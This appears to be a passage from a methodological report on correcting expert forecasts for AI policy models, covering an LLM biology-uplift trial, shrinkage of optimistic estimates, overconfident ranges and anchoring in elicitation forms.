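| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4** | **0.8** |

Superforecasters were the most accurate on both success rates. Their forecast for the internet-only group was almost right, while the virologists' was more than four times too high. The virologists may have overestimated because people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how hard it was to learn.

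The virologists look more accurate than the superforecasters if the effect is expressed as a ratio. The virologists' two medians imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 1.3, and the superforecasters' imply a doubling. A modeller who already knew that 6.6% of novices succeed without AI would therefore predict a success rate with AI of 9% using the virologists' ratio, or 13% using the superforecasters'. Both are too high, but 9% is closer to the actual 5.2%.

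This doesn't show that virologists understood the effect of AI better. A group that expects 30% of novices to succeed unaided can expect the rate to rise at most 3.3-fold, while a group that starts at 8% could expect it to rise twelvefold. Odds don't have this limit, but the virologists' forecasts still imply a smaller effect, with LLMs multiplying the odds of success by 1.6, compared with 2.2 in the superforecasters' forecasts. As with the biosecurity forecasts discussed earlier, a ratio of two group medians may not match what any individual expected.

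The groups were also small, and none of Parry and colleagues' comparisons between them was statistically significant at the 5% level. The comparison closest to significance was for the forecast about people with LLMs, where the virologists' median was 40% and everyone else's was 20% (p = 0.065). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in just over 75% of the samples. And because all 77 people were predicting the same trial, surveying more people about it wouldn't show whether superforecasters would also be the most accurate on the next one.

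### How wrong were the forecasts?

The trial's result was itself imprecise, since only four people succeeded with LLMs and five without. Two more successes would have put the LLM group ahead. How badly the forecasters did therefore depends on which of their numbers you test:

- **The success rate with LLMs:** if the true rate were 27%, as the median forecaster expected, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million.
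- **The success rate without them:** if the true rate were 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. The forecast could have been right.
- **The difference:** a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points. This rules out the forecast of 15 points and, narrowly, the superforecasters' 8.
- **The ratio:** the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial's main outcome can't rule out the forecast of 2.3.

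Results on the individual tasks suggest that LLMs helped a little. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that 69% of people with LLMs succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. The LLM group also did better on three of the other four tasks, but slightly worse on assembling DNA, where 16% succeeded compared with 18%.

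Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after seeing the data. They estimated that LLMs would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.6, and the rate of completing all three core tasks by 1.3. The forecasters probably got the direction of the effect right but overestimated its size.

The designers' optimism helped make the trial imprecise. If 18.8% of one group and 40.4% of the other had succeeded, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the effect. Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If the designers had used the superforecasters' 8% and 16% in the standard formula, they would have found that they needed about 255 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

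DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest using forecasts in this way when planning experiments, after shrinking them and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. The designers could have learned from such forecasts that 153 people might be too few.

### Why are forecasts usually too high?

One reason is that experts learn about effects from published studies, and studies that find large effects are more likely to be published. Suppose a type of school programme always raises test scores by 0.1 SD, and each study's estimate has a standard error of 0.1 SD. If journals accept only positive, statistically significant results, they publish about one study in six, and the average published effect is 0.25 SD. Someone who has read every published study will predict an effect two and a half times too large. This may partly explain why specialists in a field don't predict its results better than other people.

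The sites that agree to take part in trials can add to the problem. *The connection between varying treatment effects and the well-known optimism* (Gelman, 2015) discusses research by Hunt Allcott and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that these sites differ from others in ways that correlate with the estimated effect. If the companies with the best security teams volunteer first to test a new safeguard, an expert who has seen only those tests will overestimate its effect at other companies.

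Even when experts are right on average, the estimates that analysts focus on can be too high, because analysts pay most attention to the policies that look best. Suppose ten policies would each remove 10% of a risk, and an expert's forecast for each is equally likely to be too high or too low and is typically off by 10 percentage points. With bell-shaped errors, the highest of the ten forecasts will be about 25% on average. A funder who picks that policy will probably get a smaller effect than forecast, even though the expert wasn't biased.

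People may also have a stake in a policy's success. *Forecasting research results* describes work by Vivalt and Aidan Coville of the World Bank in which policymakers expected more of social programmes than researchers did. The policymakers were fairly sure that the programmes would do some good, but disagreed more about how much. Their jobs may have made them optimistic, or optimists may be more likely to take such jobs. Either way, a panel of people who run a policy will probably overestimate its effect.

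Telling experts about disappointing results may not be enough to correct their optimism. Ahrenshop and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, asked academics and policy practitioners to predict the results of a field trial, and told a randomly chosen group of them that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasts were too optimistic, and the pilot result hardly affected them. Forecasters who considered themselves experts in the subject were especially resistant to it. If an evidence dossier has as little influence, the modeller will have to adjust the experts' answers afterwards.

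### Shrinking a forecast

The usual adjustment is shrinkage, which moves a forecast towards the average effect of comparable policies:

**estimate = m + b(f − m)**

A modeller can adjust an expert forecast with the formula m + b × (f − m), where f is the forecast, m is the average effect in comparable cases, and b is the share of the gap between them that the modeller keeps. If experts predict that a security rule will remove 30% of a risk, comparable rules have removed 10% on average, and b is 0.5, the estimate is 10 + 0.5 × (30 − 10), or 20%. The modeller accepts the forecast unchanged if b is 1 and ignores it if b is 0.

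The right value of b depends on how much true effects vary and how large the forecasters' errors are. If the forecasters are right on average and their errors are unrelated to the true effects, then

**b = V ÷ (V + E)**

where V is the variance of the true effects and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose comparable rules have true effects with a mean of 10% and an SD of 10 percentage points. A forecast of 30% then leads to these estimates:

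| SD of forecast errors | b | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.8 | 26% |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 20% |
| 20 points | 0.2 | 14% |

In the example of ten equally good policies, the true effects don't vary, so b is 0 and the estimate for each policy is 10%. Shrinkage therefore removes the disappointment that comes from choosing the highest forecast.

b should be higher for a panel's average than for a single expert's forecast. Suppose the true effects have a variance of 100 and each expert's errors have a variance of 400, of which 100 is shared with the other experts. For one expert, b is 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 0.2. Averaging 12 experts reduces the unshared variance from 300 to 25 but leaves the shared 100, so the error variance is 125 and b rises to about 0.44. Using 0.2 for the panel would discard much of the information in its average.

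The formula does not fully correct forecasts that are too high on average. If experts typically predict 20% for rules that turn out to remove 10%, the modeller should first subtract 10 points from each forecast. A forecast of 30% becomes 20%, and shrinking this halfway towards 10% gives 15%.

Vivalt's rule of thumb also turns 30% into 15%, but it halves the forecast rather than moving it halfway towards m. If the experts expect only a 2% reduction, halving gives 1%, whereas the formula gives 6% with an m of 10%, a b of 0.5 and no correction for bias. Raising the estimate makes sense if the experts were too pessimistic about an ordinary rule, but not if their forecast was low because they noticed a loophole in this one. The modeller should read their reasons before deciding which rules are comparable.

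Finding m is often difficult even when many studies exist. *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) describes a database of 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on programmes in developing countries. A typical study's result differed from the average of similar studies by almost 100%. So if similar programmes had an average effect of 10%, a result near zero or 20% would not be unusual. Some of that variation is chance error in the studies, but if much of it is real, V is large and the modeller should put more weight on experts who know the particular case.

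### Can the same correction be used for AI policy?

The laboratory trial offers some support for halving forecasts of AI's effects. The median forecasts implied that LLMs would multiply novices' success rate by 2.25. Halving an effect on a ratio scale means taking its square root, which gives 1.5. Hong and colleagues' combined estimates were 1.4 for a typical task and 1.3 for the core sequence, but both have wide ranges and come from a single trial.

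A second experiment shows how much the choice of comparable cases matters. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices did biology tasks on a computer instead of in a laboratory, and those with LLMs were 4.2 times as accurate as those without. If an analyst shrinks a new forecast of 2.25 halfway towards past results, again on a ratio scale, using the laboratory trial's 1.4 as m gives an estimate of about 1.8. Using the computer experiment's 4.2 gives about 3.1, so shrinkage makes the estimate larger. An analyst studying people who need to work with living cells should prefer the laboratory result, but many AI policies have no measured effect to start from.

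Forecasters may also overestimate one part of a model and underestimate another. In a discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that most forecasters seem to be substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities, with some exceptions, including studies of how much AI helps people. If so, they may underestimate the baseline risk from AI and overestimate how much a policy would reduce it.

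Suppose experts predict a baseline risk of 1% and a relative reduction of 40%, which is a reduction of 0.4 percentage points. If the baseline is really 3% and the policy removes 20% of it, the true effect is 0.6 points. Halving the experts' estimate to 0.2 points would make it less accurate. It is safer to shrink the relative reduction and estimate the baseline separately, using the latest evidence on what AI can do.

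Modellers who split an effect into steps also need to avoid shrinking the estimate at every step. The four steps in the earlier audit law example gave a 17% reduction in risk. Halving each step would divide that by 16, leaving about 1%. If the bias comes mainly from one step, such as the assumption that attackers won't find another method, only that step needs adjusting. Otherwise, the modeller can multiply the original estimates and shrink the result once.

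The best way to find a suitable b would be to collect forecasts before more experiments on AI. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote up lessons from the laboratory trial and found the recorded predictions a very useful reference point (METR, 2026). The researcher suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, though later ones might be quicker to set up.

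Ten such trials would take five years and still leave b uncertain. If b were 0.5, and the true effects and forecast errors varied equally, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9. Cheaper experiments, such as tests of whether a safeguard blocks dangerous requests, could provide more data sooner, but they measure only one step in a policy's effect.

Even a good record of predicting laboratory trial results wouldn't show whether experts can predict the final harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. Given that result, the median forecast of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Another trial could test whether LLMs make novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, but not whether that would roughly double the risk of an outbreak.

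For now, modellers of AI policy also have to guess b, so it makes sense to try several values. With a forecast of 30% and an m of 10%, a b of 0.25 gives a reduction of 15%, while a b of 1 gives 30%. In the earlier example of a security rule that costs $24 million a year, the benefit would be $48 million with a 30% reduction, but the rule would only break even with a 15% reduction.

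## How overconfident are experts' ranges?

Shrinking a forecast corrects its centre but not the range around it. If an expert expects a security rule to reduce a risk by 25%, with a 90% range of 18% to 32%, a model that uses this range will assign almost no probability to a reduction of 10%. Experts are overconfident if their ranges contain the true value less often than they claim. Most professional experts have been overconfident when researchers tested them on questions with known answers.

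### Counting hits

A single miss does not show that an expert is overconfident, because a 90% range should miss one time in ten. Researchers therefore ask an expert many questions with known answers and calculate the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true answer. A calibrated expert's 90% ranges should have a hit rate close to 90%.

Suppose an expert gives twenty 90% ranges, and 11 of them contain the true value. A calibrated expert would average 18 hits. The chance that a calibrated expert would get 11 or fewer is

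**Σ C(20, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(20 − k), added up from k = 0 to k = 11**

where k is the number of hits and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k ranges are the hits. This comes to about 1 in 17,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The test says less about *how* overconfident the expert is, because 11 hits out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 74% for the long-run hit rate.

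The calculation also assumes that the misses are independent, so the result would be much less surprising if one unexpected event had caused most of them.

Most tests are shorter. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that a calibrated expert who gives ten 90% ranges has a 7% chance of missing three or more true values, a 1% chance of missing four or more, and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. But an expert whose 90% ranges contain only 70% of true values has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer out of ten. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten questions reveal only gross differences between experts.

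Passing a short test is therefore weak evidence of good calibration. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* uses a stricter test, which assumes that an expert is poorly calibrated unless there is enough evidence against this. One expert failed because their 80% ranges contained only 9 of 13 true values. A well-calibrated expert's ranges would capture 9 or fewer about a quarter of the time, so this result doesn't show that the expert was overconfident.

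### Hit rates in professional studies

The best evidence comes from the seed questions in studies that used Cooke's model. Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 of these studies, covering 530 experts and 580 questions. About three-quarters of the experts scored so badly that a calibrated expert would have less than a 5% chance of doing as badly. The test also penalises medians that are consistently too high or too low, so it doesn't only measure whether ranges are too narrow.

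Nane and Cooke (2024, *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*) looked at 6,761 forecasts from the same studies. The true values were concentrated at the extreme ends of the experts' distributions, as you would expect if the ranges were too narrow. Overconfidence was common and underconfidence was rare.

Nane and Cooke also publish detailed results for a 2018 study of ice sheets, in which 20 experts each answered 16 test questions. Between 54% and 60% of the 320 ranges contained the true value, depending on how you count cases that rounding leaves unclear. The best expert's ranges contained the true value on at least 14 of the 16 questions, and the worst expert's on at most four. On one question, 15 of the 20 experts gave ranges that were entirely above the true value.

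Other data confirm that overconfidence varies a lot. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 ranges from an older collection and found significant differences between studies, experts and questions. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that across 40 panels the question had more influence than the expert on whether a median was too high or too low, but less on whether a 90% range contained the true value. An organiser with a long record of someone's forecasts could therefore correct that person's ranges individually. With only ten test questions, a correction for the whole panel is probably safer.

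Expertise helps, but experts' ranges can still be far too narrow. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that the 75% ranges given by 93 experts contained an average of 1.82 of four pandemic outcomes (46%), compared with 0.49 (12%) for non-experts. All four outcomes came from the same pandemic, so this is closer to one test than to four independent ones.

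Seniority does not guarantee good calibration either. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions about their field. Only two scored well enough to count as calibrated, and both were surgical residents, who are still in training.

### Asking for the confidence last

Elicitors usually choose the confidence level and ask the expert for a range to match. In the three-point format, for example, the expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and the two limits must form an 80% range. Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a format with four steps:

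1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that your range contains the true value?

The expert first chooses a range and then judges how confident to be in it. This should help because people are less overconfident when they judge a range than when they produce one. In earlier research, people asked for 90% ranges gave ranges that were too narrow, but other people who saw those ranges were less than 90% confident in them.

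The format was tested on epidemiologists and public health experts predicting rates of infectious disease, and on ecologists and biologists predicting populations of marine invertebrates. Combining three studies with 79 experts, Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues found that the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. This overconfidence of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3) was much smaller than in previous research.

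Earlier studies asked different people different questions, so comparing the two formats directly is more informative. In the two studies that allowed a direct comparison, the four-step format reduced overconfidence by 0.61 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 1.18. The true benefit could therefore be tiny or very large, but the four-step format is still a sensible choice because it adds only one short question.

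Its drawback is that experts give ranges with different confidence levels, which the modeller needs to convert to a common one. The usual method stretches or shrinks each side of the range in proportion:

**new limit = best guess + (old limit − best guess) × target confidence ÷ stated confidence**

Suppose an expert's best guess for a relative reduction is 20%, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value is between 10% and 35%. To get an 80% range, the modeller multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33. The new range is about 7% to 40%.

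This rule is convenient but doesn't widen the range enough if the expert's distribution is bell-shaped. An 80% range is then 1.52 times as wide as a 60% range, so the limits should be about 5% and 43%. For a 90% range, the correct multiplier is 1.95 rather than the rule's 1.5. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* analysed only experts who had often chosen 80% or 90% themselves, partly to avoid the noise that such conversions add. Rescaling also treats the stated confidence as accurate, so it doesn't correct any overconfidence in the fourth answer.

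### Training, feedback and reasons to doubt

Many elicitors try to reduce overconfidence by training experts, but the benefit is unproven, and Hanea and colleagues list "Does de-biasing work?" among the open questions. Feedback might help, since an expert who sees that nine of their ten ranges missed the true value will probably widen the next ones. But policy experts rarely find out the true effect, so they get little of this feedback.

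Another common technique is to ask experts why they might be wrong. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes an experiment in which people chose between two answers to a question and rated their confidence. Those who first had to consider evidence against their answer were less confident. Setting a range is quite a different task, though. Asking separately for a low and a high number may also prompt people to look for contrary evidence, but it reduced overconfidence only modestly.

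Haran and colleagues got larger improvements by making people consider every possible outcome. Participants predicted a city's temperature a month ahead by giving a probability to each of a set of intervals that covered all possible temperatures, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The researchers calculated a 90% range from these answers.

| Experiment | Hit rate of ordinary 90% ranges | Hit rate with all outcomes listed |
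|---|---|---|
| 103 Pittsburgh residents, local temperature | 74% | 88% |
| 116 people online, temperature in Washington, DC | 29% | 74% |

In the first experiment, the new method produced ranges about 32°F wide, compared with 24°F for ordinary ranges. The midpoints were no closer to the truth in either experiment, so the method seems to have made people more cautious without making them better forecasters.

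It's unclear how well this would work for policy effects. Everyone has some idea of the possible temperatures in a city, while experts may disagree about whether a 60% reduction in risk is possible. Asking about intervals also led to very narrow distributions in the pilot mentioned earlier. An elicitor could still ask experts to assign a probability to every possible effect, including harmful ones, and then ask, for example, "Suppose the rule removed only 2% of the risk. What probably went wrong?" An expert who answers that attackers switched to another AI model may want to lower the bottom of their range.

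### A narrow range or a wrong centre?

A range can miss the truth because it is too narrow or because its centre is in the wrong place. These errors need different corrections. Suppose two experts each assess ten policies, and for every policy they predict a median reduction of 30% with a 90% range of 20% to 40%. For Expert F's policies, the true reductions are all between 12% and 18%. For Expert G's, half are around 15% and half are around 45%.

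Experts F and G both have a hit rate of zero, but F's ranges are wide enough and simply too high. Lowering them by 15 percentage points, to between 5% and 25%, would make them contain all ten true values. G's ranges are centred correctly on average but are much too narrow. If the modeller widens F's ranges without lowering them, the model will still use an average reduction of 30% when the true average is about 15%.

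The direction of the misses helps tell these cases apart. Nane and Cooke calculate the share of true values that fell above each expert's medians, then measure how far that share is from 50%. For 70 of the 526 experts, it was exactly 50%. Their calibration scores were better on average than the whole group's but still low, so badly placed medians explain only part of the poor calibration.

Experts tend to overestimate policy effects, so a modeller should first correct the centre of each range and then measure how many true values the corrected ranges still miss. Widening the ranges based on the original hit rate would correct for the overestimate twice.

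### Calibration on other questions

A good score on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Colson and Cooke advise drawing test questions from the expert's own field rather than using almanac questions, such as the population of Venice. Someone could give suitably wide ranges for city populations because they know they are bad at guessing them, yet not realise how little they know about cybercriminals.

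The hit rate in one study can be a poor guide to the hit rate in another, even when the questions are very similar. In experiments by Haran and colleagues, ordinary 90% ranges for temperatures a month ahead had a hit rate of 74% in one experiment and 29% in the other. The participants and cities were different, but the task was nearly the same.

Short-term forecasts in the right field are a better test, but experts can base their ranges for these on how much the outcome usually changes from quarter to quarter. An untried law has no past effects to base a range on. Its effect also depends on how companies and attackers respond, and Colson and Cooke note that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on behaviour. Experts' ranges for policy effects are therefore probably at least as overconfident as their ranges for short-term forecasts, though there is little direct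 evidence.

### Widening the ranges

A modeller can widen the experts' ranges by a stated factor and run the model again. If errors are bell-shaped and centred on zero, the hit rate determines the factor. For example, a range that catches 60% of true values extends 0.84 SDs either side of the centre, while one that catches 90% extends 1.64 SDs. The range therefore needs to be almost twice as wide. Here are the factors implied by the results above:

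| Group | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the four-step studies | 80% | 68% | 1.3 |
| Pittsburgh residents | 90% | 74% | 1.5 |
| COVID-19 experts | 75% | 46% | 1.9 |
| Ice-sheet experts | 90% | 54–60% | 2.0–2.2 |
| People online, Washington temperature | 90% | 29% | 4.4 |

A factor of 2 is a reasonable start for a single expert, but the modeller should also try 1.5 and 3. One contributor to the online discussion *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) argues that no mathematical correction will work consistently. The spread of factors in the table supports this view. Cooke also found that experts' percentage errors include so many extreme values that their average doesn't stabilise as more forecasts are added. Even a range with the right hit rate could therefore understate the size of the worst misses.

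In the earlier example, the security rule costs $24 million a year and breaks even if it removes 15% of the risk it reaches. The table assumes a bell-shaped distribution and shows what happens to an expert's range of 18% to 32%, with a median of 25%.

| Factor | 90% range | Chance that the rule costs more than it saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% to 32% | 1% |
| 2 | 11% to 39% | 12% |
| 3 | 4% to 46% | 22% |

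The expected benefit is $40 million in every row, so someone who cares only about the average would still choose the rule. Halving the expert's median to correct for optimism would reduce the expected benefit to $20 million, which is less than the cost.

The right widening factor also depends on whether the range comes from one expert or a panel. Averaging several experts' distributions already widens the range, and these averages have usually been much better calibrated than individual experts. Doubling every expert's range before averaging could therefore make the final range too wide. It makes more sense to start with the panel's unwidened average, then widen its range by a factor of 1.5 as a check.

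Widening a skewed distribution can raise its mean and accidentally make a policy look better. Expert A in the earlier averaging example had a median of 10% and a 90% range of 5% to 20%. With a lognormal curve, the mean is 11%, and the rule isn't worth its cost. If the modeller triples the width on a ratio scale, the range becomes about 1% to 80%. The mean rises to 19%, even with reductions capped at 100%, and the rule seems worthwhile only because the modeller trusts the expert less. The modeller can avoid this by lowering the median enough to keep the mean at 11%.

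## How much do anchors in the question move the answer?

Most forms that experts fill in contain numbers, such as the ends of a response scale, the figures in a worked example or the current level of a risk. Seeing a number tends to pull people's answers towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the elicitor chose that number arbitrarily, part of the estimated effect is arbitrary too, and widening the expert's range afterwards doesn't correct its centre.

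### The same trials on two sliders

DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, tested anchoring on effect sizes themselves. They asked 106 people, nearly all of them academics, PhD students or other researchers, to predict the results of three field trials. The trials covered home visits that encouraged HIV testing in Mozambique, training for teachers of entrepreneurship in Rwanda, and transfers of cash, assets and nutrition in Burkina Faso. The 772 forecasts concerned ten effects in total. The researchers randomly varied four features of the survey:

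| Feature | Versions | Average forecasts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of the slider | ±0.5 SD or ±1.0 SD | 0.12 or 0.21 SD | Below 0.01 |
| Value in an example | 0.1 SD or 0.3 SD | 0.16 or 0.17 SD | 0.53 |
| Units | Original units or SDs | 0.16 or 0.17 SD | 0.75 |
| Way of answering | Text box or slider | 0.16 or 0.17 SD | 0.93 |

Only the slider's range made a clear difference. Doubling it raised the average forecast by 75% overall. The average forecast rose for each of the ten effects, by between 0.03 SD (HIV testing) and 0.14 SD (entrepreneurship test scores).

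Forecasts on the narrow slider were probably not lower just because it stopped at 0.5 SD. If it had cut off many higher forecasts, many answers would have been at 0.5, but only one person gave that answer. Even if that person had wanted to enter 1.0 for all ten effects, the average would have risen by just 0.02 SD. Both the low and the high forecasts were higher with the wide slider.

In other surveys, the scale has both capped answers and shifted them. Markovits and Liu (2024), in *How do scale ceilings affect “compensation demand” survey responses?*, asked people how much they would want to be paid to make a video about their political beliefs. The slider stopped at $50, $100 or $200. Some people chose the maximum, but the ceiling also changed answers below it. The average answer rose from about $36 with the lowest ceiling to about $125 with the highest. Few people have a settled price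 for such a video. Markovits and Liu suggest that a ceiling can shift weakly held beliefs in this way, and an expert's guess about an untried law is probably weakly held too.

Text boxes also influence answers, even though they show no endpoints. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Hidden Influence of Numerical Formats*, people who type a number start from the lowest possible value and go slightly higher, whereas people who use a slider see both ends of the scale. In a YouGov experiment with scales from 0 to 100, people who used text boxes gave lower answers than people who used sliders. Their answers were also less accurate on six of nine questions about how many party supporters backed a policy. DellaVigna and colleagues found no such gap. Their text-box average of 0.16 SD fell between the averages for their two sliders. Whether a slider produces higher answers than a text box may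 depend on where the slider ends.

The example value may still influence forecasts as strongly, relative to its size, as the upper end of the slider does. The upper ends of the two sliders differed by 0.5 SD and the resulting forecasts by 0.09 SD, or 18% as much. The example values differed by only 0.2 SD, so an equally strong influence would have moved the forecasts by about 0.04 SD, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the example's effect (roughly −0.03 to 0.05 SD).

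Examples and units may matter much more when people don't know the right order of magnitude. In one survey of college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their estimate in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it's unclear which mattered more. Experts may be harder to sway, but an elicitor asking them for the baseline risk of a catastrophe should be wary of relying on a single format.

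The slider experiment doesn't show which range gives more accurate forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters usually overestimate effects, so a wide scale probably makes the problem worse. But the scale can be a minor source of error. For the HIV programme, the average forecast was a gain of 0.20 SD on the narrow slider and 0.23 SD on the wide one. *Knowledge, stigma, and HIV testing* (Yang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reported that the programme reduced testing by 10.9 percentage points, from a base of 26.3%. That result was measured by the coupons households redeemed at clinics, while the forecasts were about the testing households reported, for which the effects were more positive. Still, forecasters could not have predicted a reduction on a scale that started at zero.

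### Hints and irrelevant numbers

DellaVigna and colleagues offer two explanations for the slider result. Forecasters may have used the slider's range to infer which effects were plausible, or the ends of the range may have anchored their forecasts.

Such an inference can be reasonable. Someone who knows little about school programmes learns something from a slider that stops at 0.5 SD if its designer knows the literature, but is misled if the designer picked the range without much thought. An elicitor could separate the two explanations by telling respondents that a computer had chosen the range at random. If the gap between the sliders then disappeared, inference was probably the cause, and a sentence in the instructions would remove the gap.

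Research on other kinds of estimate suggests that anchors influence people at least partly because they infer something from them. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten, combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of about 0.8 SD, which remained large after correction for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random, measured something other than the quantity being estimated, or was only present in the background.

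Numbers that are only in the background seem to have little effect on people's estimates. An effect did appear in a 2008 experiment, in which 207 people estimated what share of a new phone's sales would be in the United States. The average was 58% if the phone was called the P97 and 52% if it was called the P17. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 6,826 people and got 50% and 49%, a difference that could easily be chance. Shanks and colleagues (2020) also found no significant effect from background numbers in the three studies in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, although people who had to compare their estimate with a number showed strong anchoring. They concluded that anchoring probably requires people to think about the number.

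An elicitor therefore needn't worry about the page numbers on a form, but should worry about any number that experts have to use. The previous question may also anchor their answers. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) found that incidental anchors had an average effect close to zero after correcting earlier studies for publication bias. It noted an exception in auctions of 1,477 classic cars, where bids were higher after a more expensive car. If experts assess several policies in a row, the elicitor can vary the order so that the same policy doesn't always follow the most promising one.

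### Does asking for a distribution help?

In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) tested whether anchoring is weaker when people describe a whole distribution. They asked 732 Americans, recruited online, about the price of a hotel room in Rome on a particular Saturday. Most participants first said whether the average price was higher or lower than an anchor of either $134 or $546. Some then estimated the average directly, while others drew a distribution of prices, from which the researchers calculated the average.

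| Answer | After seeing $134 | After seeing $546 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, given directly | $292 | $481 | $189 |
| Average of the distribution | $339 | $418 | About $80 |

Drawing a distribution reduced the anchoring effect by 58%. The grid on which people drew may explain part of this reduction. It ran from $0 to $799, so its middle was about $400, and both averages in the lower row are closer to $400 than those above them. People who gave the average directly had the same limits but no grid to fill. If the grid did pull answers towards its middle, the method partly replaced the anchor in the question with one in the grid.

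Both anchors also narrowed people's distributions. The average SD was $151 with no anchor, $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one. A reference value on a form could therefore make an expert seem more certain, even if that value is close to what they already believed.

An anchor can make estimates more accurate. The true average was $279.50, but people who saw no anchor drew distributions with an average of $363, so the low anchor moved estimates towards the truth. The participants were not experts, and few of them can have known much about hotels in Rome, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a policy panel.

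### Which numbers should experts see?

In protocols such as IDEA, experts give the limits before their best guess, partly so that the guess doesn't anchor the limits. The hotel experiment provides some indirect evidence on the effect of order because everyone answered a second time in the other format. People who drew a distribution first showed a gap of $145 when they later gave the average directly, compared with about $190 for people who gave the average first. This difference was significant only at the 10% level. In the distributions, the anchoring effect was about the same whichever question came first. Asking for the limits first is a sensible default because it adds no work, but calculating the mean from the expert's distribution, instead of using a separate best guess, may matter more.

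It is usually worth showing experts a baseline from good data. In the laboratory trial of AI assistance, the virologists overestimated novices' unaided success rate more than fourfold. A baseline from a similar earlier trial might have prevented much of that error. However, experts may start from the baseline and adjust too little. Suppose the baseline is 2% and an expert would otherwise estimate 1% with the policy. If the expert adjusts only four-fifths of the way from the baseline, the estimate becomes 1.2%, and the relative reduction falls from 50% to 40%. That error is tolerable compared with misjudging the baseline by a factor of four. If the baseline is a guess, asking about several baselines also keeps experts from treating any one of them as official.

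Other experts' answers are informative too, but seeing them can make a panel look more united than it is. If two experts expect reductions of 10% and 50%, and both see the average of 30% and move a quarter of the way towards it, their new answers are 15% and 45%. The average hasn't changed, but the gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 30 without anyone learning anything about the policy. The elicitor can ask those who moved what changed their mind. If the experts can't say, the modeller should use the spread of the first, private answers.

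Figures from earlier reports need the most care because they can look like measurements when they are guesses. Suppose an old report put a policy's effect at 60%, and a new panel would have said 20% on its own. After reading the report, the panel moves 30% of the way towards the old figure and says 32%. A modeller who gives the two sources equal weight gets 46% instead of 40%, because the old guess enters the calculation twice. Saeri and colleagues left numbers out of their policy descriptions to avoid similar anchoring.

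If an earlier estimate comes from a trial, experts should see it before they answer, with its confidence interval and a description of the people studied. If it comes from judgement, they should give their own estimate first, then read the earlier one and its reasoning, and revise if they want to. The elicitor keeps both the original and revised answers.

### A split-sample test

The elicitor can't avoid anchoring by choosing experts who resist it. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that researchers can't reliably measure who is susceptible. It is easier to test how the form affects answers, by randomly giving half of the experts a version with different anchors.

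The two versions should differ in only one feature, such as the ends of the scale or the value in an example, and both should be defensible. Both scales should leave room for harmful effects and for the largest benefit anyone seriously expects. Otherwise the scale could cut off some answers, and the test would mix that effect with anchoring.

Suppose 50 experts estimate the relative reduction in risk from the earlier security rule. Half use a scale from −50% to 50%, where negative values mean that the rule increases the risk, and half use a scale from −100% to 100%. The first group's average is 12% and the second's is 21%, which is the same ratio between groups as in the slider experiment. The rule costs $24 million a year. Its expected benefit is $19 million using the first average and $34 million using the second, so the rule appears worthwhile only when experts use the wider scale.
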